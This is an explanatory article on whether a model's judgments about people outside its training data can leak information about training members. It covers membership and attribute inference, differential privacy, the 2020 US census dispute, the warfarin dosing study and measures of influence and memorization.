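# Do a trained model's judgments about strangers leak information about the people it was trained on?

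## How a model trained on some people comes to judge others

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person or thing from recorded facts. Its developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure searches for rules that fit those cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. The people in the past cases are mostly different from the people the model later judges. Whether a judgment about one of these new people can reveal something about a particular person in the past cases is a question for statistics, computer security and data protection law.

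Credit scoring is a common case. According to the European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks now deploy AI, and the uses it lists include rating the creditworthiness of individuals. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the German credit agency SCHUFA, describes the assumption behind a credit score. The agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has, so every score is based partly on other people's behavior.

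### Alice, Bob and the lender

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record lists the borrower's income, job, age, postcode and debts, and whether they repaid. One record is Alice's, so she is a training member. A year later Bob applies for a loan. His record was not used in training, so he is a stranger to the model.

In logistic regression, an old and still common kind of scoring model, each fact *x* about a person gets a weight *w*, and a formula turns the weighted sum into a probability of repayment:

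p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Neural networks have far more parameters and a more complicated formula, but their training follows the same steps. Training starts from arbitrary weights, computes *p* for each past borrower and measures the error. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Alice repaid her loan, so if the model gives her a 0.6 chance of repaying, her loss is 0.51, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the average loss across all 10,000 rows. Alice's row contributes one of the 10,000 losses in that average, so it affects the final weights, though usually only slightly.

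To score Bob, the lender puts his facts into the formula with the finished weights. The lender doesn't look up Alice's row and may already have deleted it, so her record can affect Bob's score only through the weights. These usually stay fixed while the model is in use. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarizes its meetings with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring, and reports that no bank let its models keep learning after deployment. People usually make the final lending decision at these banks, though software sometimes grants small retail loans without them.

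Many models sort people into more than two classes. They return a probability for each class, called a confidence score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A lender's model has only two classes, "repays" and "defaults", and their scores add up to 1, so the model needs to return only one.

### Overfitting

Training adjusts a model to fit its training data, and a flexible enough model can fit that data too closely, which is called overfitting. *Overfitting*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, illustrates this with a map of about 60 healthy and sick trees in a square forest. Complicated shapes drawn around the trees sort all but two of them correctly. The same shapes get many trees wrong in a new batch from the same forest, because they followed chance patterns in the first batch. A model generalizes when it predicts accurately on cases outside its training data.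 To check for this, developers hold some records back as a test set and compare the model's accuracy on those records with its accuracy on the training data.

The gap between those accuracies matters for Alice because it means the model treats training members differently from everyone else. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained several models through a Google cloud service and tried to work out from each model's answers which records had been in its training data. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members.

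| What the model predicted | Accuracy on training members | Accuracy on strangers | Precision of the membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 or not (census data) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Shopping style, 2 types | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Shopping style, 100 types | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Main hospital procedure, 100 types | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

The two shopping models were trained on the same kind of records, lists of which of 600 products a customer had bought. The model with 2 types to tell apart generalized, and the guesses were worthless, while the model with 100 types overfitted, and the guesses were nearly always right.

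The income model is the closest to the lender's, and Shokri and colleagues give two possible reasons why it resisted attack. It was barely overfitted, and a model with two classes gives an observer only one number to work with. This is mildly reassuring for Alice, but overfitting was not the whole explanation even in these experiments. On the 100-type shopping task, a model built on Amazon's service had a wider gap between training and test accuracy (1.00 against 0.504) than the Google one and still leaked less. These results are also averages. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey that puts the field's definitions into a common framework, point out that a method no better than a coin toss across a whole population may still succeed against particular people, and that the risk can be much higher for outliers. The average would therefore tell Alice little if she were the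 only borrower of her kind.

### Two people, two privacy problems

Bob's problem is that the lender learns something about him that he never disclosed, such as a high chance of default. The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should tell nobody anything new about any individual. Shokri and colleagues apply this to models, where it would mean that a model must reveal nothing about its input beyond what people would have known without it. They observe that no useful model can meet that standard. Their example is a model that uncovers a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to some disease. Anyone can then infer something about the genes of a person with that trait, even if the researchers never held that person's data. The link is a population pattern, which the model would have learned without any one person's record. Taking Alice out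 of the data, or choosing a different 10,000 borrowers, would leave Bob in the same position.

Alice's problem is different. She belongs to the population too, so any pattern about borrowers like her applies to her whether or not she ever dealt with this lender. Being in the training data adds the risk that the model reveals more about her than it does about people in general. An observer can learn this extra information from a judgment about someone else, and it is unrelated to whether Bob gets his loan.

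Researchers have not always distinguished inferences about the people a model was trained on from inferences about other people. Salem and colleagues describe one kind of test that measures how well an observer can guess hidden facts about people in the training data, and a nearly identical one that measures the same for people drawn from the general population. They call it debatable whether success on the second counts as a privacy risk at all.

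### What an observer might learn about Alice

The least an observer could learn is that Alice's record was in the training data. Deciding this from a model's behavior is called membership inference, which is what Shokri and colleagues were doing when they made their guesses. If Alice took out three loans, she has three rows, and the observer may care only whether *any* of them was in the data.

In attribute inference, an observer who already knows some facts about a person tries to learn another. For example, someone who knows Alice's age, job and postcode might try to find out whether she once defaulted. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025), a paper sceptical of the whole field, describes the most obvious method, which is a series of membership guesses. The observer tries to determine whether the training data contained a row with Alice's details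 and a default, or one with the same details and no default.

An observer's success rate has to be compared with how often he would be right without the model. If 90% of borrowers repay, an observer who always guesses "repaid" is right 90% of the time without it. Salem and colleagues therefore measure an observer's advantage as (P − G) / (1 − G), where P is the success rate with the model and G the rate without it. An observer who reaches 92% with the model has an advantage of (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.2, where 1 is a perfect attack. Even that gain may not come from Alice's row in the training data. The observer may have learned from the model that people in her line of work often default, and he could have learned the same from a model trained without her row.

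The third possibility is that an attacker rebuilds the record itself, field by field, which researchers call reconstruction. Trying every combination of values is impractical for all but the smallest records. Ten fields with 100 possible values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, or about 66 bits if all are equally likely. Domingo-Ferrer compares such a search to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible from about 64 bits upward. But real records are much more predictable than keys, and there are other ways to reconstruct them. The US standards agency's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) describes work that rebuilds training records directly from a neural network's parameters.

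Finally, the observer may learn only a property of the whole group, such as the share of women among the lender's borrowers or the share who defaulted. The lender might prefer to keep this secret, but the observer learns almost nothing about Alice from it unless the group is tiny. Domingo-Ferrer gives an exception, a model that many phones train together, each on its owner's health readings. There, a property of one phone's data is a fact about one person.

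Terminology varies between papers. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, a survey of over 200 works, found that some papers call attribute inference "model inversion", a term that elsewhere means reconstruction.

For an ordinary lender, membership may be the mildest of the four, since it shows only that Alice once borrowed there. A competitor might still want the customer list. But when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive trait, membership reveals that trait. If a clinic trains a model on its HIV patients to choose drug doses, learning that Alice's record was in the training data reveals that she has HIV, even if the data have no column for the diagnosis. Membership would likewise expose borrowers if a lender trained a model only on customers in debt restructuring.

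Domingo-Ferrer objects that such a finding is rarely conclusive. Training data usually cover a sample of the population, so the record the observer found may belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, and Alice can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the data cover everyone, her membership was never a secret. This is a good argument against an observer who knows three or four facts about her, but it is weaker against one who knows her whole record, as in the case Shokri and colleagues studied, because two people seldom match on hundreds of fields. An observer can also do harm without being certain. An insurer who thinks it 80% likely that Alice was a patient at the clinic may act on that.

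### Who might be looking

Bob himself sees very little. The applicant in the SCHUFA case, whom a lender had refused, received her score and a broad outline of the method, but the agency withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. A business customer who can submit many applications and see every score can learn much more. How much more depends on whether the system returns probabilities or only decisions, and on how many queries it allows. *TabPATE* (2026) compares such observers for a newer type of model, which reads a set of private example rows when it makes a prediction instead of learning from them beforehand. Across five datasets, observers could detect whether a given row was in that set even from labels alone, and they did better when they saw probabilities or could add rows of their own.

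Someone who holds the model file can inspect the parameters and run unlimited queries unobserved. That person might not work for the lender, since banks in the ECB's sample tended to build their own models but run them on a cloud provider's machines. A customer can also gain some of the same access by sending enough queries to build a working copy of the model.

Security researchers call these positions black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the terms differently. Salem and colleagues count holding the model's parameters as white-box access. NIST uses that term only for someone who also knows the training data, and in *TabPATE* seeing probabilities is enough to give a customer grey-box access.

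The lender already has Alice's row, so it learns nothing from finding it. But only the lender can easily retrain the model without her and see what changes.

### The question, stated exactly

Let the lender train its model twice, once on all 10,000 rows and once on the 9,999 that remain without Alice's, and give both models Bob's application. If the first returns 0.71 and the second 0.70, Alice's record seems to have moved Bob's score by 0.01. This is a with-and-without comparison, and the shift is her record's influence on his score. One pair of runs is not enough, however. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two runs on identical data can disagree by 0.01 as well. The proper comparison is between the spread of scores over many runs with Alice and the spread over many runs without her. (Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far apart the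 two may be.)

The same comparison, with and without Alice's record, applies to every score the model gives. A shift too small to notice in Bob's score may become noticeable when thousands of applicants' scores shift together. Leakage is the extent to which the output depends on Alice's record, whether or not anyone can detect it. A customer who sees a score of 0.71 does not know that it would have been 0.70 without her record. To detect the difference, he would need some idea of how models trained with and without her record behave.

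An attacker would also need to know which scores to look at. Shokri and colleagues submitted the suspected member's own record to the model and studied its output. If the record was in the training data, training had adjusted the weights to fit it, so its score is the natural place to look for a trace. Suppose Alice was in the training data and Bob was not. Training never adjusted the weights to fit Bob, so detecting Alice from her own record doesn't show whether anyone could detect her from Bob's score.

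## Telling a general pattern from a trace of one person

A model can tell the lender something about Bob without leaking anything about Alice, even though her record helped to train it.

### Smoking and cancer

The usual example comes from medicine. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. From that study, anyone who sees a chain smoker in her thirties can infer that she has a high risk of lung cancer. She may resent this, since insurers can charge her more. But she was born after the study ended, so the inference rests entirely on other people's records.

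Much the same is true of the volunteers. If the researchers had left any one smoker out of the study, they would still have found the link, and his insurer would have drawn the same conclusion about him. Dwork, Smith and colleagues discuss this kind of inference in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* under the heading "The Attack that Isn't", since finding such facts is the purpose of statistics. Bassily, Groce and colleagues add in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* that it is odd to say someone's privacy is violated when the supposed violation happens whether or not he takes part.

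### Why useful statistics cannot meet Dalenius's goal

The smoking study fails Dalenius's test, because a reader who knows that someone smokes learns something new about that person's health. Adding a little noise to the results would not help, since the publisher cannot control what readers already know. Suppose a colleague knows that Bob earns €4,000 less than the lender's average borrower. Once the lender publishes the average, the colleague can work out Bob's salary, even though Bob has never borrowed there. If the lender rounds the average to the nearest thousand, the colleague still knows the salary to within €500.

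Any statistic worth publishing tells some readers something new, and a reader with the right background knowledge could always use it to learn a fact about a particular person. Dwork and colleagues conclude that only a publisher who releases nothing can promise that nobody will learn anything about an individual.

Dalenius compared an observer's beliefs before and after a release. Kifer and colleagues instead compare his beliefs after the release with those he would hold if the publisher had first replaced one person's record. The link between smoking and cancer appears in both versions, so any difference in his beliefs comes from that person's record. This is the with-and-without comparison that the lender could run on Alice, applied to an observer's beliefs.

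### Differential privacy

It is hard to say how much a given difference reveals. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, a statistical office publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data. The count is 523 with the record of a woman named Jessie and 522 without it. A reader who knows everyone else's age can deduce Jessie's from the count, but most readers learn nothing about her. The office cannot know how much its readers already know. Kifer and colleagues also suggest that statisticians would propose many different ways of drawing the inference.

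Differential privacy avoids the problem by making the output partly random. The office adds noise, so that it might publish 522, 523 or some other number whether or not Jessie's record is there. The relevant comparison is then how likely each published number is in the two cases. Formally, let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, with some randomness along the way. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *y* that differ only in one person's data, and for every possible output *o*,

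P[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) = o]

Since *x* and *y* can swap places, the inequality limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions. At ε = 0 the probabilities are equal, so the output can't depend on anyone's data and is useless. Dwork and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as a small number, no larger than 1.

For the lender, *M* is the whole training procedure and *o* is the finished model. The limit also covers anything the lender later computes from that model without going back to the training data, including Bob's score and the scores of all other applicants together. Reusing the training data weakens the limit. If the lender trains a new model on the same borrowers every month, each time with the same ε, the guarantee for a year's models together is 12ε.

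A release can violate differential privacy without exposing anyone in practice. Bassily and colleagues imagine Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. An exact average has no randomness, so it is not differentially private at any ε. But an observer would need unrealistically precise knowledge of what millions of others earn to work out one user's income from it.

### How far an observer's belief can move

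Suppose an observer wonders whether Alice's record was in the lender's data, and assume for now that he knows every other row. Before he sees the model, he has some belief about this, which he can express as odds: the probability that she was in the data divided by the probability that she wasn't. When he sees the output *o*, Bayes' rule gives his new odds:

P(in | o) / P(out | o) = [P(o | in) / P(o | out)] × [P(in) / P(out)]

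The fraction in the first square brackets is the probability of *o* with Alice's record divided by its probability without it. By definition, this fraction is between e^−ε and e^ε, so the observer's odds change by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, however clever he is. The same limit holds for an observer who knows less about the other rows, as long as learning whether Alice is present would tell him nothing about them.

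If he starts at 50%, his odds are 1 to 1, and afterwards they are at most e^ε to 1. That is a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection, because it allows an observer to go from 50% to near certainty that a person's data was in the training set. This is an upper limit, and a real observer may learn far less, but a lender who relies on that would have to test it.

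The calculation works the same way if the observer knows Alice was a borrower and wonders whether her row says "repaid" or "defaulted". But the e^ε limit does not apply to what he learns from a population pattern. Someone who knows that Alice smokes but has never heard that smoking is dangerous might put her risk of lung cancer at 1% before reading a study of smoking and at 15% afterwards. Her odds would rise about 17-fold in his estimate, even if the study used ε = 0.1. Thousands of people's records would differ between a world in which smoking is harmful and one in which it isn't, whereas the limit applies to a difference in one person's record.

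### The census dispute

A public argument about this began in 2021. The US Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, and on April 28 it released trial versions of the 2010 figures with the new noise added, at ε = 12.2 and ε = 4.5. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues at Harvard (2021), mainly examined how the noise would affect the drawing of electoral districts. It also tested whether the noise made people's race harder to guess.

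The predictor used a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses Bayes' rule to combine how common a name is in each racial or ethnic group with the racial and ethnic makeup of the person's census block. It was run on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file includes each voter's self-reported race. Using last names only, the predictor was wrong for 15.1% of voters with the original census data, 15.1% at ε = 12.2 and 15.6% at ε = 4.5. With first and middle names as well, the error rates were 10.0%, 9.9% and 10.3%.

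Kenny and colleagues considered this a serious finding because race is perhaps the most sensitive item in the census. The Bureau had adopted differential privacy largely because, in its own experiment, it had uncovered the race of 17% of respondents from published tables and commercial databases. The noise this added made it harder to draw districts of equal population, but anyone could still guess a voter's race as accurately as before.

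Ten privacy researchers replied on June 3, 2021, in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They compare the voters to a 40-year-old smoker, "Mr. S", whose raised cancer risk follows from research done before he was born, so inferring it does not violate his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they write. The prediction about a voter depends on her name and address, so it changes if she moves across the country, even though her census answer stays the same. In their view, the unchanged accuracy shows that the noisy data remained useful for statistics, which is what differential privacy is supposed to allow.

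Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation*, agree that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but they argue that this is only one definition of privacy. The public may care more, they say, about "absolute disclosure risk", meaning how confidently an outsider can work out someone's characteristics once the data are out. To measure this risk, they predicted voters' race from names alone, then added the Bureau's later release at ε = 19.61, the level chosen for the 2020 census. Adding the census data cut the error rate from 40.9% to 15.5% with last names only, and from 19.0% to 10.2% with full names. On average, the data changed the probability assigned to a voter's true race by a factor of about 2 for White voters and 14 for Asian voters.

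They add an argument from a report that the Bureau had commissioned. The census is meant to include everyone, so nobody is harmed if an observer learns that a person was in it. According to the report, the remaining risk is that the published data help someone infer the person's characteristics.

Kenny and colleagues compare the published tables with having no detailed tables at all, while Bun and colleagues compare them with tables that lack one respondent. Bun and colleagues have the better case on whether the predictor leaks any one person's census answers. Its error rate hardly moved between the original data and ε = 4.5, which suggests that it depends very little on any single record. But Kenny and colleagues point out that ε = 19.61 allows a probability to change by a factor of 328 million. At that level differential privacy guarantees next to nothing, so confidence that the tables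 hide individual answers has to rest on other evidence.

In a March 2024 letter, *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues call the contrast between "statistical inference" and "reconstruction" of records a false dichotomy, because someone who works backwards from tables to individual records is also making statistical inferences. They note that the Census Bureau's own reconstruction experiment had not measured disclosure in the way its officials later defined it. Francis (2022) argues in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that the Bureau's measure was too pessimistic and that its releases are meant to allow inferences of this kind.

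These criticisms of the experiment are fair, but the distinction still holds. One can test a reconstruction the same way as a race predictor, by checking whether it recovers the records of people in the data more accurately than it guesses the records of similar people who were left out.

### Guessing a patient's genes from a drug dose

A study of warfarin dosing allows roughly that check. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients, partly because of a gene called VKORC1. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model to the records of 2,644 patients and held back another 853. The model predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other facts.

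The attack runs the model in reverse to guess a patient's genes. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's dose and background. For each of the three possible variants of VKORC1, he puts that variant into the model and checks how close the predicted dose comes to the real one. He weights the results by how common each variant is and picks the most likely. Always guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time, and the attacker was right up to 58% of the time. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing the most common variant.

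Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to attacks of this type in a 2016 blog post. He argued that the gene affects the dose in everyone who takes the drug, so a person who learns the relationship can guess the gene of a patient who was never in the study. Bun and colleagues later raised the same objection about the census. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, includes McSherry's post as a response to these attacks.

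The figures mostly support him. For VKORC1, the attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate on the patients in the training data than on those Fredrikson and colleagues had held back, so most of its 22-point gain was available against any warfarin patient. A trace of the training patients could explain the remaining difference, which was small but still averaged above zero when the researchers split the data again in 100 different ways.

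Adding differential privacy to the linear model with ε at 1 or below removed the gap between training patients and others. Accuracy on everyone also dropped, to about 5 points above the baseline at ε = 1. The definition of differential privacy does not require this drop, which happened because the noise damaged the model. The damaged model also gave worse doses in simulated trials. The team also released a differentially private version of the dataset itself, and training patients remained easier to guess at every level tested, down to ε = 0.25. The definition allows this, because even at that level the odds may change by a factor of 1.28.

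In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2018), Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues isolate the risk to training members by defining an attacker's advantage as his success at guessing a hidden fact about people in the training data minus his success with people from the general population. For VKORC1 this advantage is about 3 points, compared with 22 when the baseline is guessing without the model. They also found that when the hidden fact has a very strong effect on the model's output, training members are no more exposed than strangers, however badly the model overfits, because such a fact is easy to infer for both.

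### Is attribute inference only imputation?

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by imputation, which means predicting a missing answer from the answers a person did give. An attribute inference attack also predicts missing information about a person, but with the help of a trained model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested how much the model adds, using census records and Texas hospital records. For attackers who can only query the model, it usually added very little. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common answer. The one attack that consistently did better than guessing was about as accurate as imputation without the model.

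The next experiments gave the attacker more access and less background knowledge. One test was to pick out Hispanic patients from the hospital records. The table shows the share of correct picks among the 100 patients each method ranked highest.

| Similar records the attacker already has | Imputation, no model | Querying the model | Inspecting the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
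| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Looking inside the model doubled an attacker's success when he had only 50 records of his own, but he hardly needed the model when he had 5,000. The model had been fitted to far more data than his 50 records, so he could learn the missing population pattern from it.

Jayaraman and Evans report that, in most such attacks, people in the training data were at no greater risk than people outside it. Differentially private training did not reduce the risk, as one would expect if the information came from the general pattern. So what the attacks inferred about Alice seems to have come mostly from that pattern rather than from her record. An attacker with little data of his own still learned a good deal about people like her and people like Bob.

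### What this means for Bob

Even if Bob's score contains no trace of Alice, and so doesn't leak her data, it may still wrong Bob. Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about herself, from confidentiality, an organization's ability to keep the information it has collected from getting out. They note that computer scientists often say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality, as in "differential privacy", which in these terms protects the confidentiality of Alice's record. Bob's complaint is about privacy in the everyday sense, and it can be justified even if the model keeps Alice's record perfectly confidential.

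Jayaraman and Evans agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that a population inference is a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about an individual, whether or not that person's data were in the training set. Such inferences can also cause practical harm. Kenny and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who never uses race directly can still discriminate by using an accurate proxy for it. For example, a lender could reject Bob because of his surname and postcode without leaking anything about any past borrower.

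I would therefore be wary when someone defends a judgment as "only statistical inference", because that is a good answer to Alice but a poor one to Bob.

### Relatives and small groups

The comparison removes one person's record, but some information is about several people. Suppose Alice and her sister are both in a clinic's data, and the sister has a hereditary disease. Removing Alice's record might not change the model. But if an observer can detect the sister's record, he learns from that leak that Alice may carry the disease too.

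Differential privacy protects groups such as families, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows. Dwork and colleagues show that for *k* people together, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, an observer who starts out 50% sure of something can become at most 73% sure if it shows only in one person's record, and 98% sure if it shows in the records of a family of four. At ε = 0.1, the limit for the family is 60%.

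The comparison can also leave out more than one person's records. Bassily and colleagues describe a database to which several schools contribute their students' records. A school may want a promise that outsiders will learn no more about any of its students than if it had contributed no records. The right comparison then leaves out all of the school's records, even though the aim is to protect each student individually.

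The line between pattern and trace depends on how many people one removes from the data. With ε = 0.1, removing a group of 100 can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee puts hardly any limit on what an observer can learn about the group as a whole. That is how a differentially private study can still discover that smoking causes cancer. If one removed every smoker, the data would no longer show the link, so by that comparison the link itself would count as a leak.

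Very small groups cause the opposite difficulty, because one person's record can be most of the pattern. If the lender's data include 2,000 drivers, Alice's row changes the share of drivers who defaulted by at most 0.05 percentage points. If they include four beekeepers, her row can change the share among beekeepers by 25 points. A census block can be just as small, and an average over 5.8 million voters would hide a few blocks where the published makeup depended heavily on one resident's answer. If Alice is the only beekeeper in the data, everything the model has learned about how beekeepers repay comes from her, and the lender's judgment of Bob, who also keeps bees, may depend on whether she paid.

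## How one person's record changes the judgment of another

Suppose the lender uses a very simple model that scores each applicant by the share of past borrowers in the same job who defaulted. Four beekeepers have borrowed and all four repaid, so a beekeeper's score is 0%. The lender then adds the record of a fifth beekeeper, Alice, who defaulted, and the score rises to one in five, or 20%. Bob, a beekeeper who has never met Alice, goes from a safe applicant to a doubtful one because of her record.

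If they were both office workers, Bob would hardly be affected. With 400 defaults among 4,000 office workers, the score is 10.00%. Alice's default makes it 401 among 4,001, or 10.02%. In general, adding one person to a group of *n* changes the group's score by

(y − m) / (n + 1)

where *m* is the default rate without her and *y* is 1 if she defaulted or 0 if she repaid. Her effect on Bob depends on how far her outcome is from the group's average and on how few people are in the group.

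To infer Alice's default from Bob's 20% score, an observer must know that the score is a plain group average, which group Bob is in, and that the group has five members, since 20% could also mean 200 defaults among 1,000. He must also know that Alice is one of the five and that the other four repaid. If he lacks only that last fact, he knows that one of the five defaulted, and the chance that it was Alice is 20% given what he knows. He needs to know much less if he sees the score twice. If a beekeeper's score was 0% last month and Alice is the only beekeeper the lender has added since then, he can conclude from any rise that she defaulted.

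As with Jessie's age, a big group doesn't protect Alice from an observer who knows all the other records. If exactly 400 of the other 4,000 office workers defaulted, a score of 10.0225% means that she defaulted, and 9.9975% means that she repaid. If the lender rounds scores to whole percentages, both become 10% and the observer learns nothing, though rounding would not help the beekeepers.

### Regression, neighbors and networks

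Most lenders use models that weigh many facts at once, but one person's record can still change another's score. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of facts, using the weights that give the smallest squared errors on the training data. Suppose the lender uses it to predict, from income alone, what share of a loan someone will repay. The prediction for Bob works out as a weighted sum of what all the past borrowers repaid, and the weight on Alice's outcome is

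w = 1/n + (x_A − x̄)(x_B − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x_A and x_B are their incomes, x̄ is the average income, and the sum runs over all *n* borrowers. (With several facts per person, *w* is x_Bᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_A, where X is the table of all the records.) Including Alice's record in the training data changes Bob's prediction by

w · (y_A − p_A)

where y_A is the share she repaid and p_A is the share that a model trained without her would have predicted. This is the group-average formula with *w* in place of 1/(n + 1).

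In a group of 10,000 borrowers, the average income is €40,000 and the standard deviation is €10,000. If Bob earns the average, Alice's weight in his prediction is 0.0001, whatever she earns. If they both earn €240,000, it is 0.0401, about 400 times as much. Suppose a model trained without Alice would have predicted that she would repay 95% of her loan, and she repaid nothing. Adding her record lowers the share Bob is predicted to repay by 3.8 percentage points if they both earn €240,000, and by about a hundredth of a point if he earns the average. Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, but a common approximation has the same form.

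A nearest-neighbor model finds the past borrower most similar to Bob and predicts the same outcome for him. If that borrower is Alice, her record alone determines the model's judgment of him. Adding a million other borrowers would not change that unless one of them resembled Bob more than she does. If Alice is not the most similar borrower, her record has no effect on the judgment.

Neural networks have no simple formula for one record's effect. The network uses the same weights for everyone, so an adjustment that raises Alice's predicted risk tends to raise it for people whose records produce similar values inside the network. A record can also change the prediction for someone who seems unrelated. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained small networks on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained with and without one person's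 record, keeping the random choices in training the same so that only the record differed. A network trained with the record of a 39-year-old service worker who had an 11th-grade education was 87% confident that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. The network trained without his record predicted that she did not. Removing his record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

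A similar test on German credit records removed 100 people one at a time and retrained the network after each removal. About 7% of the people in the dataset had a prediction that flipped in at least one of the 100 retrained networks. Predictions from linear models flipped much less often, and the few that did were all close to 50%.

These results do not show that the woman's prediction reveals anything about the service worker. When Black and Fredrikson changed only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, predictions flipped at a similar rate. Many of the flips may therefore come from the network's general instability. They are a serious problem for the woman, whose result is partly arbitrary, but an observer could learn about the service worker from her result only if his record pushed it the same way in most training runs.

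### Influence and memorization

A better measure compares how often models get a person right across many training runs. Let *i* be a training member and *j* any person, with known facts xⱼ and true outcome yⱼ. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of *i* on *j* as

infl(i, j) = P[h(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − P[h′(xⱼ) = yⱼ]

where *h* is a model trained on all the data, *h′* is a model trained on the same data without *i*, and the probabilities reflect the randomness in training. If 80% of the models trained with Alice's record predict Bob's outcome correctly, and 55% of those trained without it do, her influence on him is 0.25. Memorization is a record's influence on the prediction about the same person:

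mem(i) = infl(i, i)

If nearly every model trained with Alice's record predicts her default, and only one in ten models trained without it does, her memorization score is about 0.9.

These formulas count only changes in the predicted label. If Alice's record raises Bob's predicted risk from 30% to 45% in every run and the lender's cutoff is 50%, her influence on him is zero by this definition. A customer who sees exact scores could see effects that the formulas don't count.

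*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that the average memorization score of the training records equals the model's expected overfitting, meaning the gap between its accuracy on training members and on strangers. In the experiments by Shokri and colleagues, the shopping model with 100 types had a gap of 0.34, so its average score was roughly 0.34. Their income model had a gap of only 0.006. But a model that completely memorized 60 records in every 10,000 and none of the rest would also have an average score of 0.006.

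Measuring these quantities directly takes a great deal of computation. Feldman and Zhang calculate that removing each of 50,000 records in turn, and retraining enough times to get the error below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. The repeated runs average out the randomness in training, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each of 4,000 models on a random 70% of the data, so each record was in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200. To estimate a record's influence on a test case, they compared how often the two sets of models got that case right. They could reuse the same 4,000 models for every record and every test case. The estimates may be somewhat too high for the full data, because a record has fewer similar records in the smaller training sets.

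### Test images that depend on one training image

They applied the method to three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. They then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

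| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with exactly one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The 774 CIFAR-100 images in the last row, 7.7% of the test images, are in Bob's position. The networks never trained on them, but whether a network labels one correctly depends heavily on a single training image. Other training images may also influence them, but by less than the threshold of 0.15. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 partly because estimates near a lower threshold were unreliable. At 0.15, estimates from two separate sets of 2,000 models yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, about 82% of them the same.

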